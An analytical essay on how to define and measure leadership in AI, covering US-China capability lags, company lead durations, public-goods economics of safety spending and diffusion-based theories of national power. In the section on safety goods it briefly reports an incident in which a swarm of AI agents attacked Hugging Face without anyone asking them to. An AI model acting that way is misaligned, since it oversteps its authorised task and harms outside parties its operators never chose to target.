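# What counts as leadership in AI, and what leaders should pay for public goods

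## What a lead, a leading actor and a public good are

Leadership in artificial intelligence (AI) can mean having the most capable systems, having the most widely used ones, or supplying what others depend on. In September 2026 a dispute broke out over how much leadership is worth giving up for safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked the industry to improve its systems more slowly so that safety work could keep up. The heads of several rival companies agreed. President Donald Trump replied the next day that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026).

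Trump meant his country's lead, while Amodei worried about several leads at once. The argument is hard to follow without settling whose lead is at stake, how long it is, and what a leader would get in return for giving up some of it.

### Measuring a lead

A lead is the distance between the first actor and the next on some measure. It is usually given in months, as how much earlier the first actor had a system as good as the second actor's current best. *China's AI runs on American chips*, by the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, reports that China's best models match American models from six and a half months earlier across dozens of tests.

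The gap can look much smaller in other units. In October 2026, *China narrowing AI gap with US*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. That figure may be consistent with a gap of six and a half months. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, found that the frontier (the most capable systems in existence at a given time) has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, compared with about 8 before. A five-point gap is therefore four months at the newer pace and seven and a half at the older one. It is also about 3 percent of a top score of 150. China Daily's figure may not be based on this index, but a percentage on any such scale doesn't show how long the gap takes to close.

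Measuring a lead in months also has a weakness, because the result depends on which dates are compared. Epoch has found that Chinese models lag by about seven months on average, counting from public release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, argues that this is too short because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models in-house for months, while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. It adds two months as a personal estimate. Nine months is also the upper figure in Ahmed (2026), *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Six to nine months therefore seems a fair estimate for late 2026, though the upper end rests more on judgement than on measurement.

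The order can change on measures other than capability. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), drawing on figures from *Fortune*, reports that the United States has 74 percent of the world's compute (the chips, data centres and power that train and run AI systems), yet Chinese models had 41 percent of the previous year's downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, a larger share than American models had.

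### Companies, countries and alliances

The leading actor may be a company, a country or a group of allied countries, and companies have the shortest leads. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the capabilities index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and the next-longest stay, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The news site The Decoder counts 17 changes at the top since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks per model. These figures are for models, and a company sometimes overtakes itself, so a company can stay in front for longer than seven weeks. The country lead of seven months, or about thirty weeks, is more than four times the median stay for a model.

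A country can be far ahead while its best company is barely ahead of a domestic rival. Suppose an American company holds back its strongest model for two months of safety testing. It may well lose first place and some customers to another American company. The United States would lose little or none of its lead over China, because the domestic rival would now hold that lead, so the company that delayed would bear the whole loss.

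Alliances matter because Amodei, like many people in Washington, sees the contest as one between democracies and autocracies. The United States builds the strongest models, but its allies would also have to impose the export limits he wants on AI chips and chip-making equipment. Pacing means deliberately developing AI more slowly than is possible, but not stopping permanently. Amodei's proposal for it includes one step that a company can take alone, one that companies in democratic countries would take together, and one that requires agreement with authoritarian governments.

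Nobody has settled how large a lead a country or an alliance needs before it can safely slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead is far enough. No one had a clear answer, and the policies she looked at implied that a larger lead is always better, in which case no lead will ever be large enough to justify slowing down.

### Public goods, free riding and externalities

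Economists sort goods by whether one party's use leaves less for others (rivalry) and whether an owner can keep others out (excludability). *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives global examples. A cross-border oil reserve is a private good, both rivalrous and excludable. Ocean fish are a common good, since anyone can catch them and every catch leaves fewer. Satellite networks are a club good because many can use them at once, but the operator can shut people out. A public good, such as a stable climate or the eradication of a disease, is neither rivalrous nor excludable.

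Free riding means benefiting from a public good without helping to pay for it. It makes sense for any single party, because the party benefits whether or not it pays. Blomquist and colleagues expect companies and states to invest too little in AI safety because each investor bears the cost of its investment while the benefit spreads to everyone.

An externality is an effect of a transaction on people who aren't part of it. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) give the example of a car with faulty brakes. The fault endangers pedestrians as well as the buyer, and the danger to pedestrians is a negative externality. Better brakes create a positive externality because they also protect pedestrians, who paid nothing for them. A company has little incentive to consider either effect, since neither changes its revenue. A public good is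 the extreme case of a positive externality, one that reaches everybody.

Liability law can make a company pay for some of the harm it causes. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, used this point against Amodei. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* quotes him as telling AI companies that they face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a damaging cyberattack, so slowing down is in their own interest and they need nobody's permission to do it. He is right that part of the benefit of safety goes to the company itself, but there are reasons to think that part is small. Askell and colleagues point out that buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and so cannot pay more for a safer one. A company also cannot pay more in damages than it owns, and Amodei has in mind attacks that would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

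### The goods at issue

At a meeting in Venice in 2024, a group of scientists called on governments to recognise AI safety as a global public good. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces their call. "AI safety" here covers both an outcome, a low risk of catastrophe from AI, and the means of achieving it. The outcome is as public as a stable climate, but the means vary in how public they are.

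Safety research is work that makes AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. Anyone can use a published finding, and one person's use leaves no less for others. But the compute, funding and skilled researchers used for safety research are unavailable for capability research, which makes systems able to do more. Many safety findings also improve the product, since a more reliable model is safer and sells better. Blomquist and colleagues think nobody can cleanly separate capability from reliability, technical alignment research (getting a system to do what people intend) or scalable oversight (supervising AI work that people could not check unaided). They consider monitoring tools, testing protocols, incident-response procedures and shutdown mechanisms separable.

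Evaluation methods fall into both categories. A written protocol for testing a model is free to copy and makes no model stronger. An evaluation that depends on sophisticated AI reasoning needs advanced capability to run, and building it may advance capability further.

Until someone publishes a report on an incident, the company involved can keep the lesson to itself. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a target nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei wants every frontier company to behave as if the incident had been its own, and competitors can do that only because investigators published an account of it.

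Security standards, such as rules for protecting a model against theft, are also free to copy once written. But people who can apply them well are scarce, so the protection is less of a public good than the text.

Of the five, restraint is perhaps the purest public good, because a developer that holds back a dangerous system protects everyone, including its rivals, and cannot limit that protection to those who contributed. It can also require the greatest sacrifice from a leader, because it gives those rivals time to catch up.

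*Beyond Private or Public* (2025) classes language models as quasi-public goods, because they can serve millions of people at near-zero extra cost while their owners can still restrict access. In the scheme above, that makes them club goods, though this label slightly overstates how non-rivalrous they are, since the chips that process each query are as rivalrous as any other machine. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, comes closer to a public good. Whether it benefits the world depends on how people use it.

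Some methods improve both safety and capability, which affects what one can reasonably ask of a leader. Publishing such a method strengthens rivals, so the leader has an honest reason to keep it private. The overlap also lets a company present ordinary product work as a contribution to safety, which Blomquist and colleagues call "safety-washing".

### The forms a cost can take

Money is only the most obvious thing a leader can give up.

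- Money pays for testing, for careful collection of data, and for research into how a system might do harm.
- Compute can go to safety research instead of the next model, or a company can leave some of it unused. The loss of ground may be smaller than it looks. The Institute for Progress, a think tank whose work ChinaTalk relies on, estimates that a sixteenfold American advantage in compute should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so if the relation is steady, giving up half one's compute costs a little over three months.
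- Time goes when a company trains more slowly or releases later. The damage depends on how much being first is worth. Askell and colleagues list the advantages, such as early access to scarce talent and customers who find it a nuisance to switch, but they add that latecomers can free-ride on the front-runner's research and sometimes do better. Time spent and lead lost can also differ: Chinese labs learn from American releases, so a delayed release delays them too.
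- Disclosure costs a company secrets and sometimes reputation. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators access like that of an employee, which exposes a good deal more than a published test score.
- Lost customers follow when a safeguard makes the product worse or when a company refuses to build something profitable. Askell and colleagues mention a speed limit on self-driving cars and a refusal to sell certain kinds of facial recognition.
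- Shared profits are earnings that a leader passes on to others, for instance through a fund or through cheap access for poorer countries.

Some of these sacrifices can help rivals directly, since disclosure may teach them something and lost customers may go to them. Money spent on testing affects rivals only by leaving the leader less to spend on other things.

### A worked example

Suppose a research programme costs 100 units of currency and is worth a total of 400 to everyone who benefits. The world is 300 better off if somebody runs it.

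A leader with a 40 percent stake receives 40 percent of the benefit. If it pays the 100 alone, it gains 160 and comes out 60 ahead, while everyone else gets the remaining 240 for free. The economist Mancur Olson used the term "privileged group" for actors who will supply a public good regardless of what others do.

A leader with 20 percent of the stake gains only 80, so it won't pay the full cost of 100 alone, even though the programme is worth four times that. Five such actors could split the cost at 20 each and all come out 60 ahead. But if one drops out, the other four can pay 25 each and still come out 55 ahead, while the one that left gets its 80 for nothing. Each of the five can see this, so each has a reason to leave the payment to the others.

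Suppose the leader with 40 percent also loses position worth 70 by doing the work, because its best researchers are busy and its rivals can read the results. Its full cost is then 170 and its gain is 160, so it declines too.

| Leader's share of the stake | Gain | Direct cost | Lost position | Net result | Pays alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 160 | 100 | 0 | +60 | Yes |
| 20 percent | 80 | 100 | 0 | −20 | No |
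| 40 percent | 160 | 100 | 70 | −10 | No |

A leader with share *s* of a benefit *V* pays alone when *sV* is greater than *C* + *L*, where *C* is the direct cost and *L* is the value of the position it loses. With these numbers, its share must be more than 25 percent if it loses no position, and more than 42.5 percent if it loses position worth 70.

The share depends on whose gains are counted. A company counts only its own financial gains. Its government can also count what other firms and citizens gain, so the same programme can be a bad investment for Anthropic and a good one for the United States. An alliance with 60 percent of the stake would gain 240 and could cover even the cost of 170, but its members would have to agree on who pays, and each might try to free ride on the others.

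How much the loss of 70 matters also depends on who the rivals are. Between two companies it is mostly a transfer, since one gains roughly what the other loses, and the world is still about 300 better off. But many people would call it a real loss between rival states, possibly one far larger than 70. Amodei and Trump both see it that way when the rival is China. They disagree much more about the 400. Amodei fears catastrophic damage within a year, while Trump says that the critics are "bringing up things that won't happen".

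## Leadership as having the most capable systems

By the simplest definition, the leader in AI is whoever has the most capable systems. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the competition between the United States and China, defends this definition in detail. It divides the competition into four fronts. Intelligence is about who builds the most capable models, and domestic adoption is about how well a country uses AI in its own businesses and public services. Global distribution is about whose chips, data centres and models the rest of the world runs on, and resilience is about staying politically stable while AI changes the economy. Anthropic ranks intelligence first and wants the United States and its allies to be 12 to 24 months ahead of China on that front by 2028.

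Anthropic sells frontier models, and the policies it asks for would hold back some of its competitors. That is a reason to examine the argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### Why put capability first

The first country to have a new ability can use it while nobody else can, so even a lead of a few months can matter. Anthropic's example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find weaknesses in software and chain them into an attack without human help. Anthropic gave selected partners access in April 2026, and Firefox's developers then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to attack American infrastructure before anyone had fixed the weaknesses.

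A lead in capability is also temporary. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the best open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. A leader therefore has to keep producing new abilities, because the old ones soon become widely available.

Capability may also lead to other kinds of strength. Anthropic expects strong models to shorten research in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, and it thinks an army could field a new AI ability within weeks. Strong models also sell. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei estimated that 80 to 90 percent of a rival model's importance as a competitor comes from how strong it is, whether or not its weights are open. That was a seller's impression of his own market, and the popularity of Chinese models on Hugging Face suggests that many users will accept a weaker model if it is free.

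Anthropic concedes that having the most intelligent models isn't enough, because a country with slightly weaker ones could still come out ahead by building them into its economy and security services faster. The company also warns that calling the contest a race can mislead people, because it sees no point at which one side will have won for good. It therefore claims only that capability matters most of the four fronts, not that capability alone decides the outcome.

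### Why a lead might grow by itself

People who hold this view usually think that capability compounds, and they have two mechanisms in mind.

Two mechanisms could help a leading lab stay ahead. The first is compute. Researchers improve their training methods largely by trial and error, so a lab with more chips can run more experiments and find more improvements. Each improvement then lets the lab get more out of every chip it owns. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, which fits this account. The second is using AI for AI research. If AI does part of that work, the lab with the best model gets the most help and develops its next model sooner. Anthropic expects the two mechanisms to reinforce each other and produce a durable lead.

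A compounding lead can grow in capability while staying the same length in months. Suppose Chinese labs follow the same path as American labs seven months later, and both speed up as their models get better at research. The lag stays at seven months because Chinese labs move as fast at each stage as American labs did. But the gap in capability grows, because labs make more progress in seven months as they speed up. The lag would grow only if Chinese labs moved more slowly than American labs did at the same stage, which a shortage of chips could cause.

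Ideas also leak, which works against compounding. Epoch AI notes that they spread when researchers gossip, change employers, or reconstruct a method from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Another route is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Institute for Progress, which estimated the 13-month lead from compute alone, thinks distillation lets Chinese labs make up about six and a half of those months, according to ChinaTalk.

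The record so far gives the compounding argument little support. Epoch AI found that the gap between American and Chinese models ranged from 4 to 14 months between 2023 and late 2025. It was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed the March 2023 version of GPT-4. If America's compute had been compounding strongly into better algorithms, the gap should have widened after that, but it shrank. Anthropic replies that Chinese labs kept up by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models, which prevented the natural effect from appearing.

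Late 2026 offers a partial test of Anthropic's account, because the United States has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese firms. Ahmed reports that Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, has allegedly delayed releases for lack of chips. If Chinese models fall further behind, that would fit Anthropic's account, but it would also fit the simpler view that labs with fewer chips build weaker models, without any compounding.

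### How large the lead has to be

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had previously aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies. He said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. Amodei applied almost the same standard to AI in September 2026, when he wrote, in a passage that Qian quotes, that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible".

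Unlike a lead of a fixed number of generations, Sullivan's later standard gives a government no way to know when it has done enough. The argument for it is that if capability compounds, nobody can say in advance how large a lead will be sufficient, and a country that guesses too low may not get another chance. The strength of this argument depends on the evidence for compounding.

Anthropic specifies a lead of 12 to 24 months but offers no calculation behind the range. It reasons that with that lead, China would not match a 2028 American model until 2029 or 2030, and that democracies could use the interval to set rules for the technology.

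The compute estimates suggest roughly what such a lead would take. If a sixteenfold compute advantage gives a 13-month lead, each doubling adds about three and a quarter months. A 12-month lead then takes roughly 13 times the rival's compute, and a 24-month lead takes about 170 times. *2028* cites a study in which the United States would have around 11 times the compute of China's AI sector after tightening its restrictions. That would give a lead of a little over 11 months, even if nothing leaks. This estimate is crude because the sixteenfold figure covers only the top labs, while the elevenfold figure covers whole countries. Still, it suggests that the 12-month bottom of Anthropic's range is within reach, and that the 24-month top would require gains to compound well beyond what the historical relation between compute and capability implies.

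The frontier moves faster than it did before 2024, so a 12-month lead now also means a larger gap in capability. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced 14 index points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) came out.

### Compute ratios and percentages

Compute ratios make the American lead look enormous, but they compare inputs and don't show how good anyone's models are. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans that projects Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, which gives Nvidia a 25-fold and then a 50-fold lead. Because this compares only the yearly output of two chipmakers, it understates the gap by leaving out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, and overstates it by leaving out the Nvidia chips that Chinese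 labs already use. The sixteenfold figure is closer to what matters for building models because it compares the computing power that the top labs on each side can use, including what Chinese labs rent abroad.

The American lead looks tiny on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (June 2026), Stanford University's AI Index Report suggests that Chinese models have largely erased the American advantage in quality. That same month, David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months. Both assessments may be right, since a small difference in scores can take months to close.

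Other estimates also show the gap narrowing. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports a July estimate by the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence. The gap had averaged 10 to 15 percent over the previous 12 months. China Daily's 3 percent figure is from October.

By late November the gap looked several times larger. Ahmed gives scores from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47, which is 28 percent lower. Part of the apparent jump comes from a recent change to Artificial Analysis's tests, which lowered Chinese models' scores somewhat relative to others.

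Another index shows a much smaller gap between the same two models. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese news summary, describes a tracker by the engineer Sebastian Raschka, who uses a frozen early version of an Artificial Analysis index so that scores from different years stay comparable. On 3 December Fable 5.2 stood at 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 337, a difference of 8 percent. The two indexes put the gap at 8 percent and 28 percent within a week of each other, which is good reason to distrust any headline that gives the American lead as a percentage.

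### Months of lag

Months are easier to interpret, but their meaning depends on the counting method. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model available and finds the last date on which the leading American model was no better. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. The seven-month average covers every day since 2023 on which both countries had a scored model.

Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag as the time between its release and that of the first public closed model that scored at least as well. Most of the models he tracks were two to six months behind on release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 when it was released. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, though neither model had changed. A lag counted to the current date grows by one day each day until the developer that is behind releases a better model, and then it drops suddenly.

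This may explain much of the alarm and relief of 2026. In April the US government's AI testing centre judged DeepSeek's newest model to be about eight months behind the leading American systems. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 for text on Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead may have collapsed. But Opus 4.8 had stopped being Anthropic's flagship in June, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's index. The testing centre had also assessed only one Chinese company, so a stronger model from another could immediately shrink the national gap.

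These figures are all backward-looking. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, contrasts them with the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will need to match today's best model. Estimating it requires forecasting compute, talent and much else. The two gaps are equal only if the follower keeps advancing as fast as the leader did. Anthropic's target for 2028 is forward-looking because it concerns how long China would have to wait for an equivalent model, while Epoch's seven-month figure is backward-looking. Comparing them can mislead if Chinese labs are about to slow down.

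### Open against closed is a different comparison

Many published estimates of the lag between AI models compare open-weight models with closed ones, but people often read them as estimates of how far China is behind the United States. Epoch AI notes that the two gaps have been similar because nearly all leading Chinese models were open-weight, while the frontier American models were closed.

The lag between open-weight and closed models can differ from the lag between China and the US, though. Meta, OpenAI and Amazon have all published model weights, and Raschka's 175-day lag is for an American model, Amazon's Ergo. Alibaba, a Chinese company, did not publish the weights of Qwen3-Max. Anthropic thinks more Chinese labs are now withholding their best weights, and if they are, the open-weight lag will grow without China falling any further behind. If an American company published the weights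 of its strongest model, the open-weight lag would vanish, but Chinese developers would still be behind until they had learned from it.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of four months in January to May 2026, up from three months in January 2023 to October 2025. The four-month figure uses a generous test. Epoch re-estimated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and it counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older frontier model in at least 5 percent of those runs. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag became six months. Epoch also put the average gap at 8 index points, which is nearly seven months at a rate of 14 points a year. The estimated lag for the same models and period therefore ranges from four to nearly seven months, depending on the method.

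The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, also compared open-weight models with closed ones, by testing how well they can hack. NDTV reports that the institute found Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro to be four to seven months behind closed models, compared with a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. Both models are Chinese, so this figure comes closer than Epoch's to a comparison of countries. But a lag in hacking can be shorter or longer than a lag in general ability, because labs put different amounts of effort into different skills.

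| Estimate | Who trails whom | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, by country | Best Chinese model behind the best American one | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, by openness | Best open-weight model behind the frontier | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| US testing centre, in Axios | DeepSeek's newest model behind leading American systems | April 2026 | About 8 months |
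| UK AI Security Institute, in NDTV | Two Chinese open-weight models behind closed frontier models | 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Raschka, in HeadTopics | Each open-weight model behind public closed models, on its release day | May 2024 to December 2026 | Mostly 2 to 6 months |

Most of these estimates probably understate the lag. Epoch AI points to evidence that open-weight models do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder at the public ones. *GLM-5.3*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, describes many labs buying training data for the benchmarks they trail on. American labs do this too, but a follower has more to gain from it. This may partly explain why Raschka's frozen index, whose tests developers have had a long time to study, gives a lag of only two or three months for the newest Kimi model. Six to nine months still seems the better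 estimate of the American lead over China in late 2026.

### The lead between companies

Companies hold the lead only briefly, with a median stay of about seven weeks at the top of Epoch AI's index. That figure is based on 17 changes at the top between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026. Even OpenAI's GPT-5, a major release, stayed there for only 61 days.

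Some of these changes of leader may not be real, because Epoch counts any increase in the estimated score as a new leader, and several increases fall within the margin of error. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro came out seven weeks apart in spring 2026. The newer model was 1.6 points ahead in Epoch's data from late May and 3.4 points ahead in a later edition, after Epoch had recalculated the index, but their uncertainty ranges overlap in both editions. If Epoch had counted only clear differences, several models would have stayed at the top moderately longer.

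Both models in that pair also belong to OpenAI, so the company would not have lost any ground when GPT-5.5 Pro overtook its older model. Globaia, a website that charts the same index up to a later date, counts 12 changes between labs, so each lab has held first place for an average of a little under three months since GPT-4 lost it. Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months would be extraordinary for a company, because none has held first place that long since at least March 2023, when Epoch's comparison begins.

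### Models that nobody outside can test

Public rankings cover only models that outsiders can use. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it kept a related model, Claude Mythos 5, from general release. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* points out that independent evaluators therefore couldn't test Mythos 5. According to Epoch AI, leading labs don't always release their most capable models, for reasons of safety, commercial advantage and competition.

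Even a public model can be hard to score. Fable 5 had safeguards that blocked certain prompts, and an evaluator could either mark a refusal as a failure or pass the prompt to the older Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8 percent of the tasks in its index, so its score for Fable 5 partly reflects the older model's performance. Marking refusals as failures, however, understates what Fable 5 can do.

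Unreleased models probably make the American lead over China look shorter than it is, since American labs seem to hold models back for longer. Their effect on the order of American companies is harder to guess, because the company in third place on the public index may have the world's strongest model on its own servers, and the company in first place may have released everything it has. A lab can use its best model to build the next one whether or not it ever sells it, so the compounding argument applies to the lead in internal models, which no public index measures.

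## Leadership as adoption, market reach and standards

Anthropic ranks a country's adoption of AI below having the most capable models. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, would reverse that order. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that when a technology is useful across a whole economy, power goes to the country that spreads it best, regardless of who invented it. Economists call this spread diffusion. Others call a country the leader if the rest of the world runs on its chips and models, or if it writes the technical standards that others follow.

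### Why diffusion might matter more than invention

Ding's theory covers only general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve, say that such a technology is widely adopted, prompts further inventions and keeps improving. They find suggestive evidence that generative AI qualifies. Ding thinks electric cars don't qualify. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he points out that AI is changing the electric-car industry, for example by predicting when vehicles need maintenance, while electric cars are not changing AI. He therefore doubts that China's strength in electric cars will do much for its long-run growth.

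General-purpose technologies take a long time to produce most of their benefits. *Engines of Power* (2021), a paper on electricity, AI and military power, describes how factories got most of the benefit of electricity only after they rebuilt their power systems so that each machine had its own motor. Owners could buy electric power long before it made their factories much more productive. Ding expects AI to follow a similar course over decades, which the interview reposted as *China vs. USA* (2026) calls a "diffusion marathon".

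Ding's explanation for why some countries do this faster starts with skills. Each industry has to adapt the technology to its own work, which takes people who understand both. A few brilliant inventors can't do that for thousands of companies, so a country needs many competent engineers and schools that produce them. Ding adds that these schools also help the people who make the technology and the industries that use it share information, so that the makers learn what users need and the users learn what they could do with the technology. Close links between universities and companies help in the same way.

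The rival account, leading-sector theory, holds that a country rises by dominating innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries. The IMF (2024), in a review of Ding's book, associates it with the historian Paul Kennedy. A government that accepts this theory will fund elite research and try to stop discoveries from leaking abroad, while one that agrees with Ding will spend more on community colleges and on advice for small manufacturers.

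### Three industrial revolutions

Ding tests the two theories on three cases, and *The Innovation Fallacy* (Ding 2024) summarises two of them. The usual account of Britain's rise, from about 1780 to 1840, focuses on inventions in cotton textiles, such as the spinning jenny. Ding sides with economic historians who give more weight to the use of iron machinery across many industries. Higher education for expert scientists and engineers was better in rival countries, but Britain's mechanics' institutes taught applied mechanics to a much broader part of the population.

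The United States overtook Britain in productivity between about 1870 and 1914 without making the world's most sophisticated machinery. American firms adapted machine tools to almost every branch of industry, and by 1907 their factories had more than twice as much machine horsepower per worker as British or German ones. Ding credits land-grant schools, technical institutes and efforts to standardise screw threads and other parts.

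Japan never replaced the United States as the leading economy, though many commentators in the late twentieth century expected its strength in consumer electronics and semiconductors to threaten American leadership. Its productivity growth stalled in the 1990s. According to China Leadership Monitor, Ding found that Japanese industries that made information technology kept pace with American ones, while those that used it heavily fell far behind. Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, another review of the book, adds that America had a broad base of software engineers and computer scientists to put computers to use.

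The Japanese case is the most persuasive. Japan's financial crash at the start of the 1990s could explain a general slump, but it doesn't easily explain why the makers of computers kept up and the users did not. The American case is weaker evidence because American workers were expensive, so factory owners had a reason to buy machines no matter what their engineers had studied.

### Who is ahead in adoption

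Ding says a country with strong innovation and weak diffusion has a "diffusion deficit", a term ChinaTalk's *Jeff Ding on US vs China AI* quotes from one of his papers. Such a country is less likely to keep rising than its inventions suggest. He thinks China has this deficit and that the Soviet Union did too. In his view, central planning can spread high-speed rail, but small and medium-sized businesses adopt a general-purpose technology only when market forces lead them to.

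Many people who agree with Ding that diffusion is important think China is winning at it. The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* makes that argument. In October 2026 Kevin Rudd, a former prime minister of Australia, said that China was many steps ahead in putting AI to use.

Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, a Russian version of an essay from that magazine, disputes Rudd's claim. American companies use cloud services more than twice as often as Chinese ones, and the American market for business software is about ten times as large. These systems hold the data that an AI model needs. Small Chinese hospitals that tried to use DeepSeek lacked the systems to collect and process that data, and many hospitals, especially rural ones, still keep patient records on paper. In the United States, 95 percent of doctors use electronic records. However, this evidence shows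 more about how ready each country is to adopt AI than about how much it has adopted.

Direct surveys give conflicting results. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* compares a March 2025 McKinsey survey, which found the United States and China level, with a November 2025 Microsoft estimate, which put the United States well ahead per person but China far ahead in total users. The table adds other measures.

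| Measure | American figure | Chinese figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents using AI, March 2025 | 57 percent (North America) | 56 percent (Greater China) | CSIS |
| Working-age people using AI, November 2025 | 26.3 percent, or 57.9 million | 15.4 percent, or 150.4 million | CSIS |
| Users of a leading chatbot, late 2026 | ChatGPT, over 760 million a week | ByteDance's, about 380 million a month | 80,000 Hours |
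| Revenue of leading AI companies, late 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic, set at 100 | Six leading companies, about 10 | 80,000 Hours |
| Universities with a researcher published at a leading AI conference, 2023–24 | 150 | 38 | Minval Politika |

Which of Microsoft's two figures matters depends on how leadership is defined. Ding cares about productivity across an economy, so the share of people who use AI is more useful to him. A company that wants the widest market reach cares about the total number of users, because each one may bring revenue or data.

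The surveys show little about how deeply people use AI. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe may count the same as an engineer who has reorganised a production line around it. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, news reports described Chinese state firms, hospitals and local governments rapidly adopting its model. Analysts later found that many had put it on standalone machines without building it into their software. China's AI Plus plan aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70 percent penetration by 2027, but Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля* ("The AI race is getting out of control"), a rendering of a Foreign Policy article, notes that it isn't clear what the percentage measures.

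The count of universities is crude too, since a university qualifies with one paper by one researcher. Ding's 2024 essay gave 159 American universities and 29 Chinese ones, a ratio of more than five to one. In the newer figures the ratio is about four to one, so a diffusion deficit can shrink.

### Leadership as market reach

A country with high AI adoption may still depend on foreign suppliers. *Five Factors For AI Leadership* (Hüsch, 2025) argues that a country that only adopts AI is a consumer and can't be a leader on that basis alone. Advocates of market reach conclude that it is better to be the supplier.

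DT Next's *DeepSeek, Temu, TikTok, China tech starting to pull ahead*, an opinion essay first published in The New York Times, argues that the United States will benefit fully from AI only if the world chooses American algorithms, apps and hardware. It says Western dominance of the internet market helped America's digital economy grow to $2.6 trillion by 2022. The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* describes a choice between restricting a technology and spreading it until the rest of the world depends on it.

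Some Chinese scholars want the same thing for China. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di recommends grabbing market space in third countries as cheaply as possible, and at a loss if necessary. According to JPMorganChase, China hopes that becoming the preferred supplier of digital infrastructure in much of the developing world will bring it data, influence over standards and political leverage.

Downloads are the usual evidence of adoption. By April 2026 people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times and built over 180,000 other models from them, according to The Cipher Brief.

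These download counts probably overstate China's reach. A developer may download a model and barely use it, or download the same model many times. The counts also leave out ChatGPT and other closed models, which people use without downloading and where American companies are strongest. Revenue probably understates China's reach, because it leaves out most use of free models. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, but their share of the world's AI use could be much larger than their share of revenue.

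A download also gives the supplier less power than a sale of chips or cloud services. Once a user has an open-weight model, its developer can't take it back, and the user can replace it with another model fairly easily. Replacing chips is harder. Since Chinese models often run on American chips, one customer can count towards both countries' market share.

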